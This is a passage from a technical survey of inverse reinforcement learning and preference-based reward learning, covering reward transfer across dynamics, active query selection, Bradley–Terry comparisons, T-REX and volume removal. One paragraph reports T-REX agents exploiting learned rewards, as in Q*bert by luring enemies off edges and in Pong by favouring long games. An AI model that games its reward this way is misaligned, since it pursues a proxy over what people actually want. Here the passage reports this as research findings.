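*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) summarises general results from Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022), who showed that a learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it knows exactly how the demonstrator behaves in environments with sufficiently different dynamics, and that two environments can be enough.

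If the two environments differ only slightly, the learner needs many more demonstrations to estimate the reward precisely. Suppose that instead of swapping the actions, the second environment makes each action lead to the wrong place 10% of the time. The choices there depend on a + 0.8b. In principle this still gives the learner a second equation, but it is so close to the first that small errors in the measured frequencies turn into large errors in b. The learner would need roughly a hundred times as many demonstrations to estimate b as precisely as with the swapped environment.

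However, the second equation is hardly necessary for an environment this similar. With the shaped reward, going left in the unreliable environment is worth 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 on average and going right is worth −0.1, so the learner correctly goes left.

Villin and colleagues report that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) turn both observations into theorems by measuring angles between directions in the space of rewards. In each environment, changes to the reward in some directions can't be detected from demonstrations. In the original left-right environment, the undetectable direction raises a and lowers b by the same amount. In the swapped environment, it raises both equally, at right angles to the first. In the unreliable environment, it is only about 6 degrees from the first.

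With more states there are several such angles. The smallest is always zero, because demonstrations never reveal a constant added to the reward. If the second-smallest is large enough, demonstrations in the two environments together give a reward that transfers to any dynamics. If even the largest is small, a reward learned in one environment works well in the other. If neither condition holds, a reward learned in one environment may fail in the other, and demonstrations in both may not determine the reward precisely enough for a third environment.

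### Learning from a single environment

Often the learner has demonstrations from only one environment and cannot get more from others. Lazzati and Metelli ask what it should do in a new environment if it also has no prior knowledge about the reward. It could pick any reward that fits the demonstrations, but the example shows how badly this can turn out. It could prepare for the worst reward that fits, but this may be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss over all the rewards that fit. As in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, this amounts to planning for the average reward.

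The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. A common choice weights all rewards between −1 and 1 equally, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that this makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any demonstrations. They construct a weighting that makes all policies equally likely at the start. With this weighting, the average reward for a perfect demonstrator is 1 for the action the demonstrator took in each visited state and 0 for every other action in that state. For a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model, the average reward is log π(a | s), the reward that failed to transfer in Fu and colleagues' work.

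So averaging over all the possible explanations of a demonstration rewards imitation. Lazzati and Metelli simulated this on a 10 by 10 grid, where the demonstrator moved right for a few steps and stopped. In the new environment the arrow actions worked in reverse, but the learner mostly tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions anyway. The learner still differs from behavioural cloning because it plans ahead and can seek out states where it can repeat an action, but it loses most of the supposed advantage of inferring a reward.

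This result applies when every action in every state can have its own reward and the learner has no reason to favour any policy over another, so it doesn't show that IRL always reduces to copying. For instance, a designer who knows that the task has only a few goal states could use a prior that gives a very different average. The result does show that generalisation has to come from either prior knowledge or demonstrations from other environments.

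Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the later step of transferring a reward to another environment. They use demonstrations from a source environment and data from a target environment with different dynamics. To get a single reward, they normalise it. In each state, the designer fixes either the reward of one reference action or the average reward of a reference policy, and the demonstrations determine the rest.

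A normalisation like this does not affect behaviour in the source environment, but in a new environment it becomes a claim about what the person wants. In the left-right example, L and R each offer only one action, to end the episode, so fixing the reference rewards at zero in every state sets the rewards at L and R to zero. Only a reward of 1 for going left can then explain the person's behaviour. After the swap, the learner goes left and gets no reward. Hao and colleagues study how errors spread once a designer has chosen a normalisation, and say explicitly that they are not trying to resolve the ambiguity.

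The obvious procedure is to estimate the reward from the source data, then treat the estimate as correct while planning for the target. Any error left over from fitting the source data then carries over into the target reward. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments jointly, and prove that this cancels the effect of the leftover fitting error to a first approximation. Errors from misjudging the dynamics of either environment remain.

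They tested both procedures in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions. The reference action was to give no treatment. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, joint estimation reduced the mean squared error in the estimated values of target states from 83.4 to 6.7. But the better estimates changed few treatment decisions, so the resulting policy's shortfall from the best possible policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

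### Asking for demonstrations at chosen states

If the value of a demonstration depends on where it takes place, a learner can save a person's time by choosing where to request one. This is a form of active learning. In the simplest version, the learner names a state and asks what the person would do there.

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this idea. Their learner starts with a few demonstrations and then repeats these steps:

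1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the current belief, using PolicyWalk or a faster approximation.
2. Work out the best policy for each sampled reward.
3. In each state, measure how much these policies disagree about what to do.
4. Ask the person for an action in the state with the most disagreement, and update the belief.

The learner chooses its questions by measuring disagreement about actions, because disagreement about rewards can be misleading. In a state with only one available action, the sampled rewards may differ widely, but the person's action there reveals nothing about which reward is right. Potential shaping creates the same problem on a larger scale, since shaped rewards differ from one another but have the same optimal actions. Measuring disagreement between policies keeps the learner from asking about ambiguity that no demonstration in that environment could resolve.

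In a small test, the person wanted to reach the highest point of a curve, at 0.15 on a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1. The initial demonstrations covered only the three positions at each end. The learner then asked which way to go at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. These queries are close to repeatedly halving the interval, an efficient way to find a maximum. Melo and Lopes later developed a method based on this kind of search and proved a bound on how many samples it needs (*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2013).

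The benefit of active questions depends on how much structure the reward has. On a 15 by 15 grid with a single unknown goal, active questions needed about a third as many samples as random ones to reach the same error. Lopes and colleagues found no apparent advantage on a 10 by 10 grid where every cell had an independent reward. When there is only one goal, the right move in one cell restricts the right moves in all the others. The learner can't generalise in this way when rewards are independent, so it matters much less which cell it asks about next.

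Measures of disagreement don't account for how much reward a mistake would lose. Suppose a car is split 50–50 between two lanes whose rewards differ by only 0.1. At a later junction, it is 90% sure of the right turn, but a wrong turn would reduce the reward by 10. The disagreement is greater over the lanes, but it is better to ask about the junction.

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose questions by potential loss. For each possible starting state and each sampled reward, the learner calculates how much its best current policy would lose compared with the best policy for that reward. The 95th percentile of a state's losses is its value-at-risk, a loss that the learner is 95% sure not to exceed. The learner asks about the state with the highest value-at-risk. In the example, the value-at-risk is 0.1 for the lanes and 10 for the junction.

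In one of Brown and colleagues' grid worlds, the risk-aware rule and Lopes and colleagues' disagreement rule both selected the same cell on the right-hand side for the first question. For the second question, the disagreement rule selected another cell next to a blue area whose reward was unknown. But every route from the right-hand side crossed blue cells, so learning more about blue there couldn't improve the route. The risk-aware rule selected a cell next to a yellow area instead. On their larger grids with 48 features, the risk-aware rule reduced the policy's loss faster than the disagreement rule.

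The learner can also use the same calculation to decide when its policy is good enough to stop asking questions, such as when the highest value-at-risk falls below 5% of the best achievable reward. Brown and colleagues tested this on a table-setting task, where a robot had to learn where to put a vase or a spoon. The learner chose each question from 50 random arrangements of the table. Its placement errors were smaller than with random questions, and on average the estimated bound stayed above the actual worst error. However, the demonstrations came from rewards that the researchers had written themselves. The bound depends on the learner's belief about the reward, so the learner may stop too soon if the true reward isn't among those it considers.

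They also tried showing the person a trajectory from the learner's own policy and asking which parts were good and which were bad. A method that selected these trajectories by information gain learned more from each question, but took about 866 seconds to choose one. The risk-aware method took 0.01 seconds, which matters when a person is waiting for the next question.

### Asking for whole trajectories

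In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) have the learner choose only a starting state, from which a person demonstrates a whole trajectory. They do this because single actions can be awkward to demonstrate. A driver, for example, may find it odd to look at a frozen traffic scene and say how far to turn the wheel. For each possible start, the learner simulates the trajectories that people with different rewards would produce and estimates how much seeing one would reduce its uncertainty about the reward. It picks the start with the largest expected reduction, known as the expected information gain.

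They compared this with an earlier rule that chooses starting points from which the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict. One test grid contained a "jail" cell that the demonstrator could never leave. All actions there have the same result, so a noisy demonstrator picks among them at random, and its actions are harder to predict there than anywhere else on the grid. The earlier rule therefore selected the jail every time, and the demonstrations gave no information about the reward. The information-gain rule avoids this because it doesn't count randomness that is the same under every candidate reward.

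The learner learned more from one trajectory than from one answer about a single state. But when Bajgar and colleagues allowed as many single-state questions as an average trajectory had steps (8.8), the single-state questions did better. Each question could be asked about the most informative state, whereas many steps of a trajectory showed nothing new. On the grid with only three unknown rewards, nearly all the information was in a few cells, and even one single-state question was almost as good as a trajectory. Which type of request is better therefore depends on how much effort each takes the person. If driving for a minute takes less effort than answering nine questions, trajectories may still be better. Bajgar and colleagues used simulated demonstrators, so they couldn't measure that effort.

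### Choosing the dynamics

The experiments on chosen states and starting points all kept the dynamics fixed, so the learner could never resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment instead. This makes sense when the environment is easy to change and demonstrations are hard to collect. For example, a robotics laboratory can change an object's weight or friction, and a driving simulator can change the state of the road, but each demonstration takes a skilled person's time.

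The learner has a fixed set of environments with different dynamics and the same unknown reward. The goal is to learn a reward that works in all of them, so the measure of success is the worst-case loss, which is the largest gap in any of the environments between the best achievable result and the result of planning with the learned reward.

To choose an environment, the learner needs to know how much demonstrations there would reveal about each part of the reward. Villin and colleagues measure this with an information matrix, H(P), for each set of dynamics P. When the dynamics are deterministic, this matrix is proportional to the covariance of the trajectory features under the learner's current estimate of the demonstrator's policy. Even a small change in a feature's weight would noticeably affect which trajectories the demonstrator chooses if the feature varies a lot between the likely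 ones. If all likely trajectories have the same value for the feature, changing its weight wouldn't affect the demonstrator's behaviour, so the demonstrations contain no information about that weight.

The algorithm has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, ask for demonstrations in each environment in turn.
2. Fit one set of reward weights to all the demonstrations so far, ignoring any differences that an environment can't reveal.
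3. Using these weights, calculate H(P) for every available environment, and add up the matrices of the environments already used to get H.
4. Ask for a demonstration in the environment with the largest gain, then return to step 2.

The gain compares the new information with what the learner already has:

gain(P) = max over v of [vᵀ H(P) v / vᵀ H v]

Here v runs over the directions in reward space that the available environments can reveal. (In the experiments, the learner used a related formula that combines the gains in all directions.)

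Suppose the learner has seen ten demonstrations in the original left-right environment and one in the swapped environment. One more demonstration in the original environment would increase its information about a + b by a tenth, while one more in the swapped environment would double its information about b − a, so the learner chooses the swapped environment.

Villin and colleagues prove that with N demonstrations in total, the worst-case loss over the available environments is, with high probability, at most proportional to 1/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The warm-up must be long enough but use no more than half of the demonstrations. Under these conditions, doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound on the loss. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires four times as many demonstrations to halve the error, but it doesn't assume that the demonstrator follows a known noise model.

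The bound depends on how many independent parts of the reward the environments can reveal, but not on how many environments there are. Extra environments only lengthen the warm-up. By contrast, the corresponding bound for visiting each environment in turn gets worse with every redundant environment when only one is informative.

For dynamics outside the available set, the guarantee has a second error term for the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no available environment can reveal. Reducing this error requires a better set of environments rather than more demonstrations.

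Villin and colleagues tested the method in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations and then planned in 1,000 new environments. In the "uniformly diverse" training sets, the ten environments differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some were much more distinctive than others. The table shows the worst-case loss in the new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

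| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn (round-robin) | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Behavioural cloning from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Imitation trained for robustness across environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |

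IRL from a single environment did worse than behavioural cloning in both columns. According to the standard argument for inferring rewards, IRL should have done better, because the test used only new dynamics.

The left-right example shows how this can happen. After the swap, a learner that has cloned the person's behaviour goes left 73% of the time and right 27% of the time, so it earns 0.27 on average. With the shaped reward, left looks better than right by 3 instead of 1. A learner that plans with this reward and has the same noise therefore makes the mistake more often, going left 95% of the time and earning only 0.05. The single-environment learner in the experiment set the undetectable parts of the reward to zero instead of giving them arbitrary values as in this example, but it still did worse than cloning. Villin and colleagues attribute its poor performance to those missing parts.

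This result means that inferring a reward doesn't automatically protect against a change in dynamics. It doesn't show that cloning is better in general, because the experiment gave every action in every state its own reward, which makes the ambiguity as large as possible, and the score reflects only the worst of 1,000 environments. Single-environment IRL might do much better with a few well-chosen features.

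With demonstrations from several environments, the order reversed. In the uniformly diverse sets, even round-robin IRL had about a fifth of the loss of cloning. Part of the improvement came from the variety of environments, since robust imitation, which also used several, reached a loss of 4.9 without inferring a reward. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, round-robin IRL was barely better than cloning from one environment, and most of the improvement came from choosing the right environments. The active learner concentrated on environments that transferred well to the others and on the most isolated one. In the uniformly diverse sets, there was little reason to prefer one environment over another, and its selections were close to round-robin.

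The second experiment used 100 small mazes with the same three goals and different walls. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that round-robin reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. Choosing all the mazes before seeing any demonstrations did worse than round-robin, so the learner seems to need the earlier demonstrations to pick the next maze well.

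The best results in both experiments came from the version without a warm-up, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The theory requires a warm-up because the learner's early estimates of what each environment would reveal may be poor. The required length depends on the unknown reward, so a user can't calculate it exactly. Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the demonstrations and regard it as overly cautious.

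Villin and colleagues tested the method only in environments small enough to list every state. The reward must also be linear in known features. They suggest using a neural network to learn the features, but leave this to future work. The learner also has to plan separately for each environment whenever it updates the reward, which takes a lot of computation when there are many environments.

The demonstrators were also simulated, and the learner knew their noise level. Surprisingly, the active learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In an open maze with no reachable goal, the simulated demonstrator wanders at random, so the learner can infer that no reachable cell is better than another. This rules out many of the shaped rewards that fit the demonstrations in solvable mazes. A person in the same maze might search for a way out, walk up to the wall nearest the goal or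 give up, and a learner that expected random wandering could mistake any of these for a preference.

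## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

All the methods described so far rely on demonstrations, which can be hard to give and may not show what the person wants. Bıyık cites an experiment in which people in risky situations consistently took too much or too little risk, depending on what they stood to gain or lose. Basu, Singhal and Dragan point out in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) that people might not know what they want until they see it. To answer a comparison query, a person only has to watch two trajectories and recognise the better one.

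The disadvantage of a pairwise comparison is that each answer gives at most one bit of information. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, give the example of comparing a car that speeds up at an intersection with one that slows down. Because this question has only two possible answers, it can at best halve a set of equally likely reward functions. Singling out one of 1,000 therefore takes about ten answers, or more if the person makes mistakes or the learner could have predicted some of the answers. A demonstration, by contrast, shows an action at every step.

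### The Bradley–Terry update

With a linear reward, the difference in reward between trajectories A and B is w·Φ(A) − w·Φ(B), so the Boltzmann-rational formula for two options becomes

P(A over B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·ψ)), where ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B)

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking items from paired comparisons. The right-hand side is the logistic function, so learning from comparisons is a form of logistic regression in which each answer is one data point. If both cars drive equally fast, speed cancels out of ψ, and the answer provides no direct evidence about the weight on speed.

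The learner puts this likelihood into Bayes' rule. Unlike in IRL, the update requires no planning and no sum over all the feasible trajectories.

In the driving example, after the passenger demonstrated Mid, the car's probabilities for the hurried, balanced and cautious types were 0.29, 0.41 and 0.29. The car now shows trajectories A and B, and the passenger prefers A.

| Passenger | Belief before | Reward of A minus reward of B | Probability of preferring A | Belief after |
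|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0.29 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Balanced | 0.41 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Cautious | 0.29 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The demonstration couldn't distinguish the hurried type from the cautious one, but after one comparison the hurried type is more than seven times as likely. The car's average weights are now about (0.81, 0.36), so its best trajectory changes from Mid to A.

If the car asked the same question again and got the same answer, the probability that the passenger is the hurried type would rise to 0.68. This assumes that the passenger's errors are independent, which is doubtful for a repeated question, since someone who misjudged the two trajectories once may well misjudge them again.

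### The geometry of an answer

Each possible set of weights is a point in a space with one axis per feature. For any question, the points where w·ψ = 0 form a plane through the origin, at right angles to ψ. A scores higher on one side of the plane and B on the other. The example has only two features, so the plane is a line, which contains all the points where speed and gap have equal weights. The hurried and cautious types lie on opposite sides of it, and the balanced type lies on it.

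Because people sometimes make mistakes, the logistic likelihood lowers the belief in weights that are inconsistent with an answer but doesn't eliminate them. The likelihood falls gradually across the answer's plane, from near 1 far away on the consistent side, to one half on the plane, to near 0 far away on the other side. Later answers can therefore correct for a mistake. If each answer instead eliminated everything on the inconsistent side of its plane, several correct answers would leave a wedge of weights consistent with all of them, but a single wrong answer would permanently eliminate the true weights.

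The log-likelihood of an answer, −log(1 + exp(−β w·ψ)), is a concave function of w, meaning that it never curves upwards. Multiplying likelihoods adds their logarithms, and a sum of concave functions is concave. A uniform prior over weights of length at most 1 preserves this property, as does a demonstration under the maximum-entropy model. The learner's belief is therefore log-concave and can't have two separate peaks, however many answers the learner collects. Contradictory answers only move or flatten the peak. Sadigh and colleagues also use a log-concave distribution over candidate rewards.

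The learner still can't easily turn this shape into exact probabilities, because the rescaling requires an integral over all possible weights. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) represents the belief by a sample of weight vectors, drawn with the Metropolis algorithm, the same rule PolicyWalk uses to accept or reject small random changes. Each step here needs only a few multiplications, whereas PolicyWalk has to check its plan after every proposal. The paper uses an adaptive version that adjusts its proposals to the spread of the previous samples, which helps when the answers have determined some combinations of weights precisely and left others uncertain. Because the belief has no separate peaks, the sampler can't get stuck on a minor one.

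To speed up sampling, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) replaces the logistic function with a simpler log-concave one, min(1, exp(w·ψ)), which leaves the belief on the chosen side unchanged and lowers it exponentially on the other. This approximation can change the resulting belief. In the example, it gives the hurried and balanced types the same likelihood of 1, which discards the evidence that a hurried passenger would choose A more reliably than a balanced one. The belief becomes 0.39, 0.55 and 0.05, so the balanced type is still the most likely.

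### Weight alignment

Researchers often measure progress by weight alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the believed weights and the true weights w*:

alignment = average over w of (w · w*) / (|w| |w*|)

A value of 1 means that the learner has recovered the direction of the true weights, and 0 means that its weights are on average at right angles to them. The measure does not depend on the length of the weight vector, which is sensible because a longer vector has the same effect as a higher rationality coefficient. If the passenger in the example is hurried, the comparison raises the alignment from 0.59 to 0.81. If the passenger is balanced, the alignment stays at 0.83, because the answer only shifts probability between two types that are equally far from the true one.

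Alignment can be a poor guide to behaviour. The weights (1, 0.68) and (0.68, 1) have an alignment of only 0.93, but Mid is the best trajectory for both. The weights (1, 0.68) and (1, 0.65) have an alignment above 0.999, but the second pair makes A the best trajectory. A passenger with weights (1, 0.68) loses just 0.016 units of reward if the car takes A instead of Mid, but can lose much more from the same angle between weights when the trajectories' features differ more. Alignment also depends on the units. Measuring the gap in centimetres instead of metres makes that feature 100 times larger and its weight 100 times smaller, which can change the alignment without changing any behaviour.

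For this reason, Basu and colleagues also measure regret. They plan with the learned weights in several test environments and calculate how much less true reward these plans get than the best plans. Both measures require the true weights, which researchers know only for simulated people. In studies with real people, the participants have to judge the resulting behaviour instead.

### Richer answers

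A learner can get more than one bit by asking for a different kind of answer. The table gives the maximum for some typical sizes. The actual amount is lower when people make mistakes or when some answers are more likely than others.

| Format | What the person does | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two trajectories | 1 bit |
| Ordinal label | Calls one trajectory bad, neutral or good | 1.6 bits |
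| Best of several | Picks the best of four trajectories | 2 bits |
| Comparison with a feature query | Picks the better of two and names the most important of seven features | 3.8 bits |
| Scaled answer | Puts a slider in one of 21 positions | 4.4 bits |
| Ranking | Puts six trajectories in order | 9.5 bits |

When a person picks the best of several trajectories, the Boltzmann-rational formula still applies, with more terms in the denominator. For a full ranking, the usual choice is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats the ranking as a series of picks, first the best trajectory, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The learner multiplies the probabilities of these picks. A hurried passenger would rank A first with probability 0.63 and then Mid above B with probability 0.77, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49. A ranking gives more information than a single pick but takes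 more effort, since the person has to watch and remember six trajectories.

A scaled answer shows how strongly the person prefers one trajectory. In Bıyık's version, the person sets a slider between −1 and 1. Without noise, its position is the difference in reward between the two trajectories divided by the difference at which the person would push it all the way. A comparison restricts the weights to one side of a plane, while an exact slider position between the two ends restricts them to a surface. Bıyık proves that, without noise, the worst-case error with slider answers is never larger than with comparisons for the same questions. Results from a driving simulation and two studies with a drink-serving robot suggest that people's slider answers also significantly improve learning.

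But people may use the slider differently. Bıyık's model ties each person's scale to the largest reward difference that person could experience. For the balanced passenger in the example, this is the difference of 0.28 between Mid and either extreme, so this passenger could push the slider all the way to Mid when comparing it with A. The cautious passenger prefers Mid to A by 1.2 but would push the slider only 60% of the way. The learner therefore has to infer each person's scale along with the weights.

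Ordinal labels are useful when bad trajectories are unpleasant to experience. Bıyık describes a study in which people wore a robotic exoskeleton, labeled each gait and compared it with the previous one. The comparisons showed which of two gaits was better, but both could have been uncomfortable, so the learner used the labels to estimate which gaits to avoid.

Basu and colleagues add a feature query, which asks the person which feature was most responsible for their preference. They assume that people usually name the feature for which the difference between the trajectories, multiplied by the feature's weight, is largest. If the passenger who chose A over B also named speed, the probability of this answer would be 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12 for the three types. The answer would therefore provide as much evidence as a second, independent comparison.

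Basu and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with seven features. Ten students each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with feature queries, then judged the two learned rewards in ten new environments. The students preferred the trajectory from the feature-query reward 74% of the time. In a pilot study, people's estimated rationality coefficient was also higher with feature queries (5.65 versus 1.6). Basu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the algorithm chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare. But the main study gave both methods the same number of comparisons, and each feature query asked for a second answer, so the result doesn't show that feature queries made better use of people's time. The method also requires features that people can understand.

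In simulation, letting people answer "I don't know" to the feature question raised the final probability of one set of true weights from 0.012 to 0.016. When the learner anticipated such answers while choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.003. A more accurate model of the person doesn't necessarily improve learning if the rule that chooses the questions uses it poorly.

### When the answers come from different people

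The assumption that one reward function explains all the answers, which has held so far, fails if half the passengers are hurried and half are cautious. Together they prefer A to B 50% of the time, the same as a group of balanced passengers, and A to Mid 46% of the time, compared with 43% for the balanced group. Fitting one reward to the mixed group's answers could easily suggest that everyone likes Mid best, although it is nobody's favourite.

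Rankings make the two groups easier to tell apart because they show which preferences occur together. Hurried and cautious passengers usually rank Mid second. Under the Plackett–Luce model, Mid comes second in 51% of the mixed group's rankings but only 34% of the balanced group's.

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use this idea to learn several reward functions and the share of answers that comes from each, without knowing who gave which answer. They build on theoretical work by Zhibing Zhao and colleagues, which implies that pairwise comparisons can't always separate the groups. With rankings of K trajectories, unlimited data is enough to separate M groups, apart from exceptional cases, if

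M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Rankings of six trajectories are therefore enough for two groups, and rankings of eight for up to six groups. The belief is no longer log-concave, because swapping the two groups' weights and shares gives an equally good explanation of the data. Bıyık found that running several Metropolis samplers in parallel represents such a belief better than running one.

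In simulations with 100 pairs of people, the error of a learner with two reward functions fell over 15 rankings, while a learner with one reward function hardly improved. Myers and colleagues also collected rankings from 13 pairs of people with different preferences about where a robot should put a banana. That study compared ways of choosing questions, so it provides less evidence about whether learning separate rewards helps. The designer has to specify the number of groups in advance, although trying several numbers may reveal the right one.

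### Outperforming the demonstrator

Comparisons can also make poor demonstrations useful. Standard IRL fits a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so if the demonstrator performs badly, the learner usually does too. Suppose a novice drives a course at 20 mph and again at 30 mph, and says the second attempt was better. A learner can extrapolate that faster is better and try 40 mph, but the ranking doesn't show the speed at which the person would become frightened.

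Brown, Goo and colleagues tested the idea in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). Their method, T-REX, takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network to predict rewards that make higher-ranked demonstrations likely to be preferred to lower-ranked ones under the Bradley–Terry model. T-REX avoids the trivial solution of zero reward everywhere, because that reward makes any demonstration optimal but can't explain a ranking.

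For the video game experiments, the researchers took 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained reinforcement learning agents and ranked them by their true scores. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so for most games T-REX trained on 6,000 pairs of short clips, labelling the clip from the better demonstration as the winner. That clip never started earlier in the game than the other, which encourages the network to reward progress. The researchers hid the on-screen score from the network. They then trained a new agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

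In another version, crowd workers watched pairs of demonstrations and picked the better one in each pair. The table shows the game scores for both versions and how often the workers' majority choice matched the true ranking.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX with true rankings | T-REX with workers' choices | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
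| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games with true rankings and in five with the workers' choices. It also beat two imitation methods in seven games, though those methods didn't have the rankings. The T-REX scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

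Higher scores don't always mean that T-REX inferred the right reward. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly for new trajectories, and the agent scored well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, which none of the demonstrations had shown. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning. The evidence that T-REX inferred the right reward is stronger in games such as Breakout and Space Invaders, where the learned reward accurately predicted the scores of trajectories that were much better than any demonstration.

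T-REX was also trained on recordings of human novices, which the researchers again ranked by true score, and it beat the best novice attempt in three of five games. In Video Pinball it scored 20,000, compared with 4,210 for the best novice. It failed at Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which, like Hero, involve navigating a maze while pursuing several objectives.

T-REX's results on simulated robots varied with the robot's body. With the weakest demonstrations, a two-legged runner travelled 46.9 units, compared with 12.5 in the best demonstration. With better demonstrations, a four-legged robot travelled only 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 in the best demonstration. T-REX did almost as well on most of these tasks when Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations in the order the learning agent produced them, assuming that the agent improved with practice.

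The experiments showed that a learner could outperform its demonstrator without a hand-written reward or further questions during training. Brown, Goo and Niekum's D-REX (2019) reduced the need for rankings by training a behavioural clone of the demonstrator, adding increasing amounts of noise to its actions and assuming that noisier behaviour is worse. In 2020, Brown, Russell Coleman and colleagues introduced Bayesian REX, which again infers a probability distribution over rewards. It trains a network to supply the features, then keeps them fixed and samples only the final layer of weights. Each Metropolis step therefore takes as little computation as with hand-designed features, and the method can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

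## Choosing comparisons by volume removal

The car in the example has only three questions to choose from. A real car could show its passenger any two trajectories that it can physically drive, in any traffic situation, so it needs an acquisition rule to pick a pair. Sadigh and colleagues proposed volume removal, and much of the later work on active comparisons builds on this rule or tries to improve it. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method and results in detail.

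### Scoring a question

Volume removal applies Bayes' rule to each answer without the final rescaling. A likelihood is never more than 1, so each answer can only lower the belief, and the belief's total, called the volume, shrinks.

Suppose the car initially gives each passenger type a probability of one third. It asks "A or B?" and the passenger prefers A. The unnormalized probabilities become 0.29 for hurried, 0.17 for balanced and 0.04 for cautious. They add up to 0.5, so the answer removed half of the volume. In general, the fraction of the volume that remains equals the probability the car gave that answer beforehand, so less likely answers remove more.

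The car has to choose its question before it knows the answer. Sadigh's rule calculates the expected volume removed for each of the two possible answers and takes the smaller one as the question's score:

score = min { E[1 − P(first option | w)], E[1 − P(second option | w)] }

Here E is the average over the current belief. The table shows how likely each type of passenger is to pick the first option, and the resulting scores.

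| Question | Hurried | Balanced | Cautious | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A or Mid | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B or Mid | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For "A or Mid?", the answer A would remove 0.55 of the volume and Mid would remove 0.45, so the score is 0.45. The car therefore asks "A or B?". The volumes removed by a question's two answers always add up to 1, so no question can score more than 0.5, and a question scores 0.5 when the car assigns both answers equal probability.

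### Synthesising two trajectories

Sadigh's algorithm starts with a uniform belief over all weights of length at most 1, then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a sample of weight vectors from the current belief with the Metropolis algorithm.
2. Find a traffic scenario and two trajectories that maximise the score.
3. Show the person both trajectories and ask which is better.
4. Multiply the belief by the likelihood of the answer.

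Step 2 was the main novelty, because earlier methods usually picked questions from a fixed list, while Sadigh's algorithm builds each one from scratch. The two trajectories in a question share the same scenario, which consists of the starting state and the actions of the other cars, so the person compares two ways of driving rather than two traffic situations.

It can do this because the score is a smooth function of the cars' actions. With M sampled weight vectors, the expected volume removed by an answer is approximately

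(1/M) Σ [1 − P(answer | wᵢ)]

The score depends on the difference in features between the two trajectories, which depends, through the dynamics, on the starting state and the actions. The algorithm can therefore calculate how a little more steering or braking at any moment would change the score, and adjust all the actions together to increase it. Because it adjusts actions rather than positions, the car could drive every trajectory it produces. It can also construct situations that are rare in ordinary driving data, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

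The disadvantage is that the score has many local peaks. The search climbs to one of them, which may not be the highest.

### What the guarantee covers

The algorithm is greedy, meaning it picks the best next question without considering how it will affect later ones. Planning the best whole sequence is intractable in general, because each question can depend on all the earlier answers. Sadigh proves that the greedy approach removes nearly as much volume as the best possible strategy if it can ask somewhat more questions.

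The proof uses two properties of the volume removed. An answer never restores volume that earlier answers removed, and the amount a question can be expected to remove never increases as other answers come in, since less is left to remove. The second property, a form of diminishing returns, is called adaptive submodularity. A known theorem about such quantities says that if the best strategy removes a volume OPT in k questions, then l greedy questions remove on average at least

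(1 − e^(−l/k)) × OPT

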